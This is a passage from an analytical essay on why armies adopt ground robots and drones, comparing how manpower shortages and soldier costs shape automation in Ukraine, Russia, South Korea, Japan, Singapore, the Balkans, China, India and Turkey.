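The argument is plausible, but Bidochko makes it in a few sentences at the end of an essay, without examples of Russian inquiries or loss reports. It also can't by itself explain why the two armies differ, because both inherited the same accounting. Something else must have led Ukraine to change, and the shortage of soldiers is the obvious candidate. If so, accounting rules might delay an army's response to a shortage without preventing it.

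Russian officers also use up huge numbers of small aerial drones, so they don't protect every machine at the expense of their soldiers. They may treat a small drone as ammunition and a ground robot as a vehicle. Comparing the forms that Russian and Ukrainian officers must file after losing each kind of machine could test this.

### How far Russia is behind

Russia has a substantial ground robot programme. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented models, at least 20 of which have been used in combat, but thinks Russia runs far fewer missions than Ukraine. In July 2026 an officer of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said Russia was increasing production but remained well behind Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія нарощує виробництво НРК, але все ще відстає від України* (2026). Rivero, by contrast, says both countries are mass-producing ground robots.

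Most figures on Russian robots are Ukrainian counts of the robots Ukraine has hit. The table lists these counts beside Ukraine's own missions. The counts come from Ukrinform's *Підрозділи безпілотних систем цьогоріч уразили понад 4000 російських НРК* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Ukrainian supply and evacuation missions | Russian ground robots hit, according to Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
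| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,663 | 370 |
| July | 19,935 | 456 |
| August | 25,136 (revised) | 511 |
| September | 28,491 | 498 |
| October | 31,398 | 466 |

Ukraine's defence ministry counted another 258 Russian ground robots hit in the first 23 days of November, bringing its total for 2026 to 4,073. Ukraine's General Staff keeps a separate tally that goes back to 2022 but stood at only 3,213 on the same date, as Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The ministry's count includes robots that Ukrainian drones disabled without destroying, which might explain some of the difference.

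The number of hits on Russian robots depends on how many Russia uses, how well it hides them and how many drones are looking for them, but a comparison with Ukraine's losses is still informative. A Ukrainian brigade that loses two to five robots a day loses about 60 to 155 a month. Three to eight such brigades would lose as many robots as Ukraine reported for the entire Russian army in October. Russia therefore probably had fewer robots on the roads than Ukraine, unless it was much better at protecting them.

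A Russian figure suggests that the gap is smaller. In November 2026 Lieutenant General Vladimir Konovalov, a senior logistics officer, said that Russian ground robots had delivered more than 25,000 tonnes of cargo that year, according to Lenta.ru's *Наземные роботы ВС России доставили свыше 25 тысяч тонн грузов* (2026). Ukraine's 171,000 missions would have moved about 34,000 tonnes if each had carried 200 kilograms. But some missions were to fetch casualties, and others carried less. With an average load of 150 kilograms, Ukraine's total would be just under 26,000 tonnes.

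Konovalov has an interest in reporting a large number, and the total might also include cargo that robots moved well behind the front, where a truck could have carried it. If even half the total is accurate, Russian robots make tens of thousands of deliveries a year. The evidence supports the claim that Russia lags in using ground robots, but not the claim that an army with replaceable infantry has no use for them.

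Ukraine's defence ministry says that when Russia loses robots, it has to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs instead. If the ministry is right, Russian commanders already prefer robots for some of these runs.

### Explanations other than price

Russia's use of aerial drones counts against any simple claim that cheap soldiers make an army slow to automate. Bidochko describes Russian raids with so many Shahed attack drones that Ukraine would have run out of Western missiles if it had fired them at every drone. Ukraine built cheap interceptor drones instead, and Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds. Russia also copies successful Ukrainian designs and mass-produces them.

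Cheap manpower may still slow the adoption of those autonomous systems that do soldiers' work. Shaheds mostly replace missiles and aircraft, since infantry cannot strike power stations hundreds of kilometres away, while a ground robot on a supply run replaces the soldier who would have carried the load. An army that can easily replace its soldiers might therefore buy huge numbers of aerial drones and relatively few ground robots, as Russia has done. Cheap manpower could explain this pattern, but so could several other factors.

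One of them is communications. Early ground robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes through the area that drones can reach are now often 15 to 20 kilometres long. A robot behind a ruin or in a ditch also easily loses its radio signal. When Rivero used a bomb disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, signal loss was the most common reason his team's missions failed. Ukrainian units can switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, relay drones and the Starlink satellite network. Bidochko says Ukraine has an advantage in communications, which Russia's planned Rassvet satellites could reduce. A Russian commander without a reliable link might send soldiers even if he would much rather send a robot.

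Access to parts is a less convincing explanation. InformNapalm's *Kurier UGV* (2026) traces Chinese electronics and batteries to the developers of the Kurier, one of Russia's best-known ground robots. Ukraine's drones and robots also depend mainly on Chinese components, so both countries can buy what they need from China, at least for now.

Ukraine also had reasons to adopt aerial drones that were unrelated to the price of soldiers. FPV drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera, spread through its army in 2023, when artillery shells were scarce. A long delay in American military aid in 2024 worsened the shortage. Annual production grew from several thousand in 2022 to a projected 5 million in 2026. Many of these drones replaced shells rather than soldiers, so their adoption was mostly a switch from one kind of equipment to another. It also created workshops, pilots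 and suppliers that later made it easier to build ground robots.

Ukraine has a faster design cycle as well. More than 200 manufacturers make ground robots, and an operator who finds a fault can often speak directly to an engineer. A workshop near the front can change a radio frequency or a frame and try again. Bidochko considers this Ukraine's main advantage over Russia, which has more people, more money and a larger arms industry. Russia might have been slower to develop good robots even if its soldiers had been as scarce as Ukraine's.

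The two armies also need ground robots for different tasks. Ukraine spends more time defending fixed positions, and ground robots work best on repeated trips along known routes. Russia attacks more, often with small groups of infantry, and robots are much worse at moving with an attack over unfamiliar ground. If the armies swapped roles, some of the gap might disappear.

Drone surveillance covers both sides of the front, so a pickup or stretcher party on an open road may come under attack within minutes. In the supply run model, a higher chance of death strengthens the case for a robot, whatever the soldier is paid. This helps explain why both armies began using ground robots in large numbers at about the same stage of the war, even though they recruit so differently, but it can't explain why Ukraine uses more of them.

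Ukraine's shortage of soldiers probably explains part of that difference, since its commanders have a stronger reason than Russian ones to avoid losing people they can't replace. But Ukraine also had better communications, faster designers and a defensive war, and two armies are too few to separate these influences well. Comparing Ukrainian brigades would be more useful. If those with the fewest infantry adopted robots first, even when others had the same equipment and faced the same danger, the case that scarcity drives adoption would be much stronger.

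A return to mobilisation in Russia might provide another test. Kluge thinks the Kremlin could eventually do this, less to save money than to take control of recruitment back from gangs and desperate local officials. The army would then get soldiers without paying such large bonuses, while its satellite links, factories and supply routes would stay much the same at first. If cheap soldiers discourage automation, Russia's orders for ground robots should grow more slowly. If Vasquez is right, they should grow faster, because the Kremlin would have to worry more about each death.

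## Countries running short of recruits: South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea, Japan and Singapore are short of recruits in peacetime. Ukraine ran short during a war, so it is hard to separate the effect of its shortage from that of the danger to its soldiers. Soldiers in the other three countries rarely die on duty, so the main reason to replace them is to save labour, which should favour autonomy over remote control. All three countries are also rich and good at making electronics, so if a shortage of recruits alone could bring robots into service, it should have done so there.

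| | South Korea | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Draft, 18 months in the army | Volunteers | Draft, about two years |
| Young cohort | 230,000 men aged 20 in 2025, down 30% in six years | 1.06 million 18-year-olds in 2024, down 42% in thirty years | About 17,000 boys born in 2024, compared with 20,000 in 2008 |
| Monthly pay | $540 to $1,080 for a conscript | About $2,350 for a 20-year-old | About $600 for a new conscript |
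| Active troops | 450,000 | About 220,000 | About 50,000 |
| Projection | 350,000 by 2040 | 130,000 by 2045 | Navy 30% smaller by 2044 |

### South Korea: fewer conscripts at higher pay

South Korea's forces shrank from 563,000 troops in 2019 to 450,000 in 2025, according to a defence ministry report described in *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (Kim, 2025). The ministry considered the 2025 total 50,000 too few. At the end of 2022, the forces were only 20,000 below their authorised strength of 500,000, according to *Shrinking Military Forces... Defense Industry Bears Heavy Burden in Advanced Weapon Development* (The Asia Business Daily).

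The shortage depends on how long men serve as well as on how many there are. If 180,000 men a year serve for 18 months, the army has 270,000 conscripts at any time. With 24 months, it would have 360,000. The extra 90,000 would more than cover the present gap, although 21,000 of the missing troops are career non-commissioned officers, whom a longer draft wouldn't supply. South Korean men served for 36 months in 1953, and governments have since shortened the term. Kim reports that the military cites its improved capabilities as a key reason. If so, better equipment helped shrink the army, and the shortage is partly a result of modernisation as well as a reason for it.

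Longer service will help less as the cohort shrinks. The number of men fit for active duty has fallen by 29 percent in a decade, and a state research institute expects it to reach the 100,000 range by 2038, according to the trade publication Army Technology. If 120,000 men a year served, even a 24-month term would keep only 240,000 conscripts in uniform at a time.

South Korean conscripts have also become much more expensive. A conscript with the rank of sergeant, normally the highest a draftee reaches, earned 216,000 won a month in 2017, or 16 percent of the minimum wage. In 2025 he earned 1.5 million won, or 72 percent. The increase didn't bring in more conscripts, because nearly every fit man already has to serve. It may have made career sergeants harder to find, because a conscript sergeant's pay and the state's contribution to his savings now add up to about the basic pay of a new career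 sergeant.

South Korea's government has so far spent far more on raising conscripts' pay than on replacing them. If 270,000 conscripts each earn 900,000 won a month more than conscripts did in 2017, the increase costs about $2.1 billion a year. The analysis firm GlobalData expects the country's spending on ground robots to reach about $140 million by 2036.

### What the South Korean army actually uses

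South Korea's army relies on cameras and fence sensors at the border with North Korea to do some of the watching that sentries used to do. This equipment can reduce the number of sentries, but the army still needs alert operators to judge the alarms and patrols to investigate them. In January 2022, cameras filmed a man climbing the fence into North Korea and an alarm went off, but the soldiers who checked found nothing wrong. The same man had come south over the fence in November 2020, when the sensors failed to set off an alarm.

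Robotic vehicles have taken longer. In 2023 two South Korean companies, Hanwha Aerospace and Hyundai Rotem, were developing six-wheeled electric vehicles that can follow a soldier, drive themselves or take remote commands. In July 2026 the procurement agency chose Hanwha's Arion-SMET for mass production. The army should get it in 2027 or 2028 and use it for tasks such as carrying supplies, scouting and clearing mines.

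GlobalData's analyst calls such vehicles an "arithmetic" necessity, given the fall in recruits. But the firm expects the Arion-SMET to account for only about $35 million, almost a quarter of the projected $140 million. That would buy 350 vehicles at a hypothetical $100,000 each. Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, though most were much simpler. Either the forecast is far too low or South Korea doesn't plan to replace many soldiers with ground robots.

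The army's work with Hyundai is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 the defence ministry confirmed it was discussing cooperation with the company, as Bloomberg's *South Korea exploring using Hyundai robots as army numbers fall* (2026) reports. Local media mentioned Spot, a four-legged robot, and a wearable frame that supports the shoulders, and said the army was considering only noncombat jobs. In August the army, the industry ministry and Hyundai signed a memorandum, described in The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Safeguard Servicemembers Using Physical AI*. They agreed to test robots for jobs such as moving supplies and inspecting perimeters, but the army didn't commit to buying any.

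South Korea's fire service was quicker. By February 2026 it had two firefighting robots in live use, both based on Hyundai Rotem's military vehicle, according to Hyundai Motor Group (2026). The company donated them, so the fire service didn't have to decide whether they were worth the price. Fire crews also don't face enemy radio jamming, which makes remote-controlled robots much easier to use.

### Japan: paying more for volunteers

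Japan has no draft, so its shortage shows up in empty posts and rising pay. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2024, its military, the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), hired 9,959 people, or 51 percent of its target, according to The Japan Times (2024). It hired even fewer the following year. The share of privates' posts that were filled fell from 80.7 percent in fiscal 2020 to 60.7 percent in fiscal 2024, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Challenges in Reinforcing the Human Resource Base of the SDF* (2026). Employers were offering 3.7 jobs for each school-leaver looking for one.

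Japan's government responded by raising pay. By March 2026 a 20-year-old in the forces earned about ¥4.51 million a year plus allowances, ¥1.23 million more than three years earlier, according to *Defense of Japan 2026* (Ministry of Defense, 2026). Recruitment rose by 14.9 percent in fiscal 2025, to 11,177. The defence minister credited better pay and conditions, new career plans and the work of recruiters (Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, June 16, 2026*, 2026). The 11,177 recruits were about three-quarters of the planned number, which had been reduced from 19,598 two years earlier to about 15,000.

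These figures give a rough idea of what an additional recruit costs, assuming that higher pay accounts for the whole increase in recruits between fiscal 2023 and 2025 and that recruits earn what the ministry's 20-year-old does. The 2023 recruits would have cost ¥32.7 billion a year at the old pay, and the 2025 recruits cost ¥50.4 billion at the new pay. The military is therefore spending ¥17.7 billion more to get 1,218 more people, or about ¥14.6 million each. That is more than three times what each of them earns, because recruits who would have joined anyway get the rise too. The true figure is lower if recruitment would have kept falling without the rise, and higher if it includes the rises for people already serving.

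A recruit costs the ministry about $91,000 a year, so a fairly expensive robot that replaces one could still save the ministry money, though it would not necessarily save the country money.

### Japan's drones and small crews

Japan's 2026 defence budget includes ¥277.3 billion for uncrewed systems, compared with ¥581.4 billion for recruiting and keeping people, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Progress and Budget in Fundamental Reinforcement of Defense Capabilities* (2026). About ¥100.1 billion of the uncrewed-systems money is for SHIELD, a coastal defence network of ten kinds of aerial, surface and underwater drones. Most of them would attack ships, landing craft or vehicles. The ministry wants the network in place by March 2028.

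The timing of Japan's spending on uncrewed systems doesn't fit a simple response to the recruit shortage. Japan budgeted ¥179 billion for these systems in fiscal 2023, ¥115 billion in 2024 and ¥111 billion in 2025, so spending fell while privates were becoming much harder to find. It then more than doubled in 2026. That increase could be a delayed response to the shortage, since planning takes time, but Japan was also watching the war in Ukraine. The Ministry of Defense's *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026) justifies the build-up with both population decline and the success of cheap drones against expensive Russian ships and bombers.

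SHIELD also isn't mainly a way to save labour. An attack drone that sinks a landing craft does the work of a missile, and someone still has to store it, launch it, and steer or supervise it. The part most relevant to manpower is one of the smallest, a ¥2.3 billion test of ways to control several kinds of drones at once. If it works, each operator could handle more drones.

Much of the equipment isn't in daily use yet. The 2026 budget pays for 956 sets of small reconnaissance drones and four SeaGuardians, large surveillance drones that the navy has flown on trial since 2023. The ministry has asked for another ¥292.2 billion for 17 SeaGuardians in fiscal 2027 (Naval News, *Japan's Record FY2027 Budget Request*, 2026). In a June 2025 test, Japan used an uncrewed vehicle to dispose of a real underwater mine for the first time. Japan may also struggle to build its own small drones, because Chinese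 imports dominate its commercial market (Yamaguchi, *Japan doubled defense spending to counter China*, 2026).

Japan has gone further with smaller ship crews. Its Mogami-class frigates, which began entering service in 2022, have crews of about 90, while some older destroyers of similar size needed about 220. Twelve ships with 130 fewer sailors each would need 1,560 fewer people in total, more than the rise in annual recruitment between fiscal 2023 and 2025. The navy is also building 1,920-tonne patrol vessels with crews of about 30. The saving will be smaller if Japan has to put some sailors back to keep up with maintenance, as the US Navy did.

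### Singapore: cheap conscripts, but few of them

Singapore is a useful test because it pays its conscripts little but already drafts nearly every fit man. A recruit receives roughly S$800 a month, about a seventh of the median full-time income, so pay alone gives Singapore little reason to replace conscripts with machines. But it can't get many more conscripts, which puts it in the same position as the hypothetical battalion that needed eight robots once the law had capped its number of cheap soldiers.

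Singapore's then defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, called the falling number of service members the armed forces' "greatest internal challenge", according to Đại biểu Nhân dân's *Singapore army invests in uncrewed systems to address manpower shortages*. The navy expects to have 30 percent fewer people by 2044. That decline, about 2 percent a year, is slow enough for the navy to shrink its crews as it replaces its ships. It has started to do so with its Littoral Mission Vessels, which have a core crew of 23, while the much smaller patrol vessels they replaced needed about 30. In early 2025 it also began to patrol the Singapore Strait with remotely controlled uncrewed boats.

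The armed forces also try to give conscripts and reservists jobs that match their civilian skills, which could shorten the training they need to maintain drones.

Singapore's example supports the idea that a cap on conscripts can encourage automation even when their pay is low. But the country is rich, spends heavily on defence and has a strong engineering sector, so it might have bought uncrewed boats even with twice as many conscripts.

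### Finding people instead of machines

Governments short of recruits have options besides automation. In *Suppose They Held a War and Nobody Came*, a RAND study of American allies in Europe and East Asia, Cormarie, Dalzell and colleagues (2025) discuss eight possible reforms and think each country should work out which of these suit its own shortage. They found that governments have mostly tried similar measures and failed to reverse the trend, and they suggest that more radical reforms may be necessary. They also warn that a shortage can make a force more expensive as well as less capable.

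Countries short of recruits can also accept older ones, as Japan did in 2018 when it raised the maximum age from 26 to 32. As a result, it had about as many people to recruit from in 2024 as it did thirty years earlier. But it can't easily raise the limit again, and it expects the number of people aged 18 to 32 to fall from 17.3 million to 12.8 million by 2045.

Japan also wants women to make up 13 percent of its troops by March 2036, up from 9 percent, according to AFP's *Japan aims to boost women troops as it struggles to enlist* (2026). If the number of men stayed the same, that would add about 10,000 women. At the end of fiscal 2024, the forces had filled 89.1 percent of their 247,154 posts (Asia News Network's *Japan’s defence ministry to extend reemployment support for SDF personnel* (2026)), so the added women would fill more than a third of the vacancies.

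Keeping trained people may matter even more. About 1,000 fewer people quit in mid-career in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, and the forces hired 1,453 more, for a combined gain of about 2,450 people. Japan's projection, based on recruitment and departures following the shrinking population, shows the forces losing about 4,300 people a year until 2045. If Japan could sustain the gain, it would, without using robots, at first offset more than half of that loss.

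The ministry still concludes that such measures won't be enough, and plans to combine them with uncrewed systems, automation and more use of contractors. But each success in finding people makes the need for robots a little less urgent, and a government that can meet its targets by hiring women and keeping its sergeants may put off the harder job of reorganising units around machines.

### The Balkan counter-case

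An essay in the online magazine Meer argues that the Balkan states have a similar shortage of troops but can't rely on AI or robots to make up for it. Bulgaria ended its draft in 2007, and in 2023 its military of about 30,000 was short 6,000 people. If 30,000 is the number serving, about 17 percent of posts were empty, compared with about 10 percent in South Korea and 11 percent in Japan. If a shortage of troops were enough to make a military adopt robots, Bulgaria should be ahead of both countries.

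The Balkan states have responded mainly by looking for more recruits. Serbia and Croatia have moved to restore conscription. Croatia's draft lasts only two months, probably because the army lacks instructors and training facilities. Two months is too short to train robot technicians. Part of Serbia's shortage comes from how it treats its soldiers, who are leaving and complain of low wages, long hours and promotion through personal connections.

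Meer offers little evidence that money or industry is the obstacle to robots, and there are counterexamples. The Croatian company DOK-ING has sold remote-controlled mine-clearing vehicles to the US Army, and Serbia has had Chinese armed drones since 2020. A Balkan government can therefore get some machines if it wants them, but it probably can't afford enough machines and maintenance technicians to replace thousands of soldiers. According to the essay, a shrinking population also means fewer specialists and less tax revenue.

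### Price or sheer lack of numbers?

In a volunteer force, a shortage of recruits depends largely on pay. Japan could recruit more people by raising pay, which it has begun to do. When its defense ministry says it can't find enough recruits, it partly means it can't find them at a cost the government will accept. As recruits become more expensive, machines become better value, much as the least-cost model predicts.

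A robot that does the work of an empty post saves no wages, because nobody was being paid to do it. If Japan had filled all of its roughly 27,000 empty posts with 20-year-olds, their pay would have been about ¥121 billion a year, more than the SHIELD budget for 2026. A finance ministry that never had to find this money will see the robots as new spending, which the defence ministry has to justify by the work that isn't getting done. So far Japan's defence ministry has added machines without giving up posts. Its authorised strength stayed at 247,154 in fiscal 2026, while its budget for uncrewed systems more than doubled.

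In South Korea and Singapore, the shortage of recruits is probably a much stronger reason to automate than the cost of conscripts. Neither country can get many more conscripts by paying them better, and Singapore is automating even though its conscripts are cheap. South Korea's experience also suggests that raising pay has only a weak effect on automation. A conscript sergeant's pay rose almost sevenfold between 2017 and 2025, but the government didn't choose a multipurpose ground robot for mass production until 2026, when the army was already far below its target size. Long vehicle development times could explain part of that delay.

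Extending service in South Korea would better separate the effect of troop numbers from the effect of cost. If the government went back to 24 months without changing monthly pay, the army would have many more conscripts at about the same monthly cost each. If it then ordered fewer robots, that would suggest it had been buying them mainly because it was short of troops.

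## Large or low-paid armies: China, India, Turkey and Israel

South Korea, Japan and Singapore want machines partly because they can't find enough people. China and India have far more young people than their armies could use, and Turkey and Israel draft soldiers at low pay. If cheap manpower slows automation, all four should have adopted it late, but only India seems to have done so, and its soldiers cost much more than their pay suggests. Israel was among the first countries to use surveillance drones in war, Turkey has sold armed drones to more than thirty countries, and China is trying out military robots for many jobs.

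An army might use drones to watch a border while conscripts guard the barracks, so the price of soldiers could matter for one job and not for another.

### China: fewer soldiers and a bigger budget

Gartzke counted 3.9 million people in the Chinese military in 1989, and it now has about 2 million. Some of that drop came from reorganisation rather than from machines replacing soldiers. In the 1990s, for example, Beijing moved several army divisions into the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that isn't included in the official defence budget.

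Chinese soldiers have become more expensive. AsiaNews' *Pay raise of 50% for Chinese soldiers* reported in 2009 that a recruit's basic pay would rise to around 1,000 yuan a month, or about €100. In 2021 the South China Morning Post reported a further rise of 40 percent, which would take one colonel's income above 20,000 yuan a month. Civilian wages rose too, and the average annual wage at urban non-private employers reached 106,837 yuan in 2021, about five times the 2006 level, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *The Average Annual Wage of Persons Employed in Urban Non-private Units* (2022). Even so, the Heritage Foundation (2020), an American think tank, considers the cost of labour the most important difference between the Chinese and American defence budgets.

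As wages rose, equipment's share of Chinese military spending grew from about a third in the mid-2000s to 42.4 percent in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* If soldiers became five times as expensive relative to equipment, as the rise in urban wages suggests, the least-cost formula gives an elasticity of about 1.24. That is close to the historical estimates, but it may be a coincidence, because the calculation combines soldiers' pay with training and maintenance, which the Chinese accounts list separately.

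Budget growth mattered more than the change in shares. After inflation, Chinese military spending rose from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025. At the shares above, equipment spending would have grown from about $29 billion to $142 billion. If equipment's share had stayed at a third, it would still have reached $112 billion. China could therefore have bought most of its new equipment without changing how it divided its budget. It also had a military reason to buy. CSIS dates the start of serious modernisation to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, which exposed how little China could do to deter foreign intervention.

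### How cheap machines can outweigh cheap soldiers

In the least-cost model, cheap robots can outweigh the effect of cheap soldiers. Suppose a Chinese soldier costs a quarter as much as an American one, and a Chinese robot only an eighth as much. A soldier is then twice as expensive relative to a robot in China as in the United States. With an elasticity of 1.2, the Chinese army should have 2.3 times as many robots per soldier as the American army.

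China's manufacturing industry makes such prices plausible. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024. They installed 354,000 in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. American factories installed about 38,500.

Factory robots share suppliers with robots that can carry ammunition. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked in military production at Airbus, argues that autonomous boats, aircraft and four-legged robots use the same kinds of batteries, sensors and motors as civilian robots. Vision of Humanity, which summarises his argument, reports that Chinese firms had close to 90 percent of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025. The Chinese company Unitree launched a robot dog in 2023 for about $1,600, whereas the American Spot cost about $75,000 when it went on general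 sale in 2020. Spot is sturdier and carries more, but an army that expects to lose its robots might prefer dozens of the cheaper ones.

Expensive labour in factories, not in the army, may have helped to create this industry. The robotics federation's president credits a national strategy that China began ten years ago, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), but the federation also expects labour shortages to keep demand growing. Chinese factories that buy robots to replace costly workers thus lower the price of robots for an army whose recruits are still inexpensive. Foreign armies with cheap soldiers can buy the same machines and parts.

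### A supply run in Tibet

Until 2020, Chinese soldiers carried dried vegetables and canned food on foot to four border stations in the mountains of Motuo, in Tibet. A delivery took about 120 soldiers two or three days, according to Defense Mirror's *China Deploys Drones to Support Motuo Frontline Soldiers in Tibet*. The army then brought in ten cargo drones that take off, fly and land automatically. Global Times' *PLA drones support Motuo frontline soldiers in Tibet for first time* (2020) reports that each can carry 15 to 25 kilograms and fly 20 kilometres fully loaded. If each soldier and each drone carried 20 kilograms, each drone would have to make twelve deliveries to move the same load.

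Whether the drones save money depends on whether soldiers' time is valued at army pay or civilian wages. A delivery on foot took roughly 300 soldier-days, which cost the army about 10,000 yuan at a recruit's basic pay in 2009 but were worth about 88,000 yuan at the average urban wage in 2021. If the ten drones cost 1 million yuan in total, ignoring repairs and staff, they would have to replace 100 deliveries to pay for themselves at the recruit's pay, but only twelve at the urban wage. With one delivery a month, that would take more than eight years at the recruit's pay and one year at the urban wage.

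According to the press reports, the army made the change because of landslides and heavy snow on the route, and because drones could bring fresh meat, fruit and eggs. The reports may reflect what the army wanted to publicise, but these are good reasons to use drones even if the carriers cost nothing.

Most of the other Chinese evidence comes from exercises. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, lists tests of uncrewed supply since 2019, including one in September 2020 in which the navy used more than 20 drones. Defense One (2025) describes practice deliveries to mountain and coastal units. Vartanian, an analyst at the US Army War College, reports that in a January 2025 test in Xinjiang, a damaged road stopped the trucks, and soldiers finished the delivery with drones, robot dogs, a small all-terrain cart and exoskeletons. The exoskeletons are powered frames that help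 soldiers carry more, so they make soldiers more useful instead of replacing them.

The Chinese army is still training with ground robots. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows troops practising with robot dogs and drones in August 2026. That month the army's newspaper urged researchers to move robots from laboratories to military training grounds faster, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Dance Floor to War* (2026). Ukraine was meanwhile running more than 25,000 ground robot missions a month. China has more money and factories than Ukraine, but it is at peace and its supply parties are not under fire.

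### Enough recruits, but a shortage of skills

Chinese births fell from 18.3 million in 2016 to 7.92 million in 2025. The demographer Nicholas Eberstadt expects the number of Chinese people aged 18 to 23 to fall by more than half by 2050 (*China's Coming Population Crash Scrambles the Global Balance of Power*, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026).

China's army would still have enough young men. About 4 million of the babies born in 2025 were boys, so if the army wanted 400,000 men a year when they grew up, it would need one in ten. Singapore already drafts nearly every fit man. RAND researchers concluded that China will need fewer recruits than now, but better ones, according to Small Wars Journal. Two RAND experts found that the army has struggled to attract graduates of the best universities, the National Guard Association of the United States reports. A shortage of engineers gives the army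 a reason to want robots, but it could also delay them.

Low birth rates might also make Chinese leaders more afraid of casualties. *One Child, One Soldier* (Ryan 2026) cites a Chinese military professor's estimate, now more than ten years old, that at least 70 percent of Chinese soldiers, and 80 percent of combat troops, come from one-child families. For many of these families, a soldier's death would end the family line. In the supply run model, that would raise the value the state places on avoiding a death, whatever it pays the soldier. But China last fought a major war in 1979, so nobody knows how its public would react.

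Higher pay may add to the pressure later. Ifri's *Modernizing the People's Liberation Army* (2022) predicts that population ageing will strain China's defence budget and military wages in the medium and long term, but will have little immediate effect on the army.

### India: cheap to hire, expensive to keep

India has no draft, but its armed forces attract plenty of applicants. In 2022 the air force received about 750,000 applications for roughly 3,000 posts under a new recruitment scheme. Yet *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Ali, 2026) reports that the three services together were about 119,000 people short, or 8 percent of their authorised strength. One reason is that the army stopped recruiting for about two years during the pandemic.

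With so many applicants, India can hire soldiers cheaply, but it then has to pay most of them a pension for life. In 1965 the minimum service for soldiers below officer rank was seven years, too short to earn a pension. The minimum later rose to 17 years, and soldiers qualify for a pension after 15, so nearly all of them get one. India now has about 3.3 million military pensioners, including former civilian staff, and fewer than 1.4 million people in uniform.

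| Part of India's defence budget, 2026–27 | Billion rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 1,710 | 22% |
| Pensions | 1,713 | 22% |
| Capital outlay, mainly equipment | 2,310 | 29% |
| Maintenance and other costs | 2,113 | 27% |

Suppose a soldier joins at 19, earns 600,000 rupees a year for 17 years, and then draws a pension of 300,000 rupees a year until he dies at 74. He receives 10.2 million rupees in pay and 11.4 million in pension. If the government set money aside for the pension while he served, at an interest rate of 3 percent above inflation, it would need about 310,000 rupees a year. The soldier therefore costs about 910,000 rupees a year, roughly 50 percent more than his pay. A robot that did his job for 800,000 rupees a year would look too expensive compared with his pay alone, but would save the government money over time.

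India's defence ministry pays military pensions from its own budget, so its officials can see the cost. But most of that money goes to soldiers who have already retired. Buying a robot today doesn't reduce that spending, and the purchase competes with pensions for money.

Pensions grew from 16 percent of the defence budget in 2000–01 to 22 percent in 2026–27. If their share had stayed the same and the difference had gone to capital outlay, capital outlay would now receive about 35 percent of the budget instead of 29. The growth in pensions therefore seems to crowd out a good deal of equipment, but it can't explain the whole shortfall from the 40 percent that a parliamentary committee recommends. Capital outlay was only about 22.9 percent in the budget of February 1999, before most of that growth, according to ThePrint.

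India's army has suffered most from old equipment. The committee found in 2023 that only 15 percent of its equipment was of the newest generation, half the ideal share. Auditors reported in 2019 that troops at high altitude had to reuse old gear because purchases of clothing and equipment were up to four years late. India approved its Light Combat Aircraft in 1983, and the air force received it in 2016. Such delays will probably slow the adoption of robots too, and the price of soldiers does not cause them.

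### What Agnipath changes

In June 2022 India introduced Agnipath, under which recruits below officer rank serve for four years. The services may keep up to a quarter of each batch, and the rest leave with a payment of about 1.17 million rupees and no pension. The government wanted a younger force, and Ali expects the scheme to lower pension costs in the long term as well.

Agnipath recruits started on 30,000 rupees a month, rising to 40,000 in the fourth year, an average of about 420,000 rupees a year. Half of their leaving payment comes from their wages, and the government pays the other half, which adds about 146,000 rupees a year. A short-service soldier therefore costs around 566,000 rupees a year before allowances and training, so the robot, at 800,000, is no longer worth buying.

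Agnipath makes soldiers cheaper, which weakens the case for replacing them but also frees money for machines. A planner comparing a robot with a short-service recruit can already see the lower cost, but the pension savings will mostly start around 2039, when soldiers recruited in 2022 would have finished 17 years of service. Short service also makes robot technicians harder to keep.

India's equipment spending has risen since the scheme began, but probably because of the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, when Pakistan used swarms of drones against Indian military areas. In the next budget, capital outlay on the services rose from 26.4 to 28 percent of total defence spending, and pensions fell from 23.6 to 21.8 percent, according to IDSA's *Ministry of Defence 2026–27 Budget Estimates*.

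India has used the Israeli Heron drone since 2002, and in October 2024 it agreed to buy 31 large MQ-9B drones from the United States for about $3.5 billion. The army has also built 819 drones itself, and the air force ordered a swarm system from an Indian start-up for 3 billion rupees, just over a thousandth of one year's capital budget. The army has bought about 100 four-legged robots to carry supplies. India lacks China's advantage in cheap machines, since its factories installed only about 10,500 industrial robots in 2025.

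### Turkey: unpaid labour and home-made drones

Turkish law calls a conscript private's pay *harçlık*, or pocket money. Since 2019 most conscripts have served six months, and those who pay a fee serve one month. In the first half of 2025 the fee was about 243,000 lira, eleven times the monthly minimum wage after tax.

The fee means that some conscripts cost the state more than they appear to. When a man who would have paid it serves the full six months instead, the treasury loses 243,000 lira and the army gets five more months of his time. That is almost 49,000 lira a month, more than twice the minimum wage. If the army's budget reflected that loss, it would be careful about giving him low-value work such as guarding a car park. But the loss falls on the treasury, and his commander still gets his labour almost free.

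Turkey adopted drones early despite having a conscript army. It bought American Gnat surveillance drones in the 1990s and ordered ten Herons from Israel in 2005. Its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, first flew in 2014. By 2016 Turkey was using the armed version to attack the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a militant group that had fought the Turkish state since 1984.

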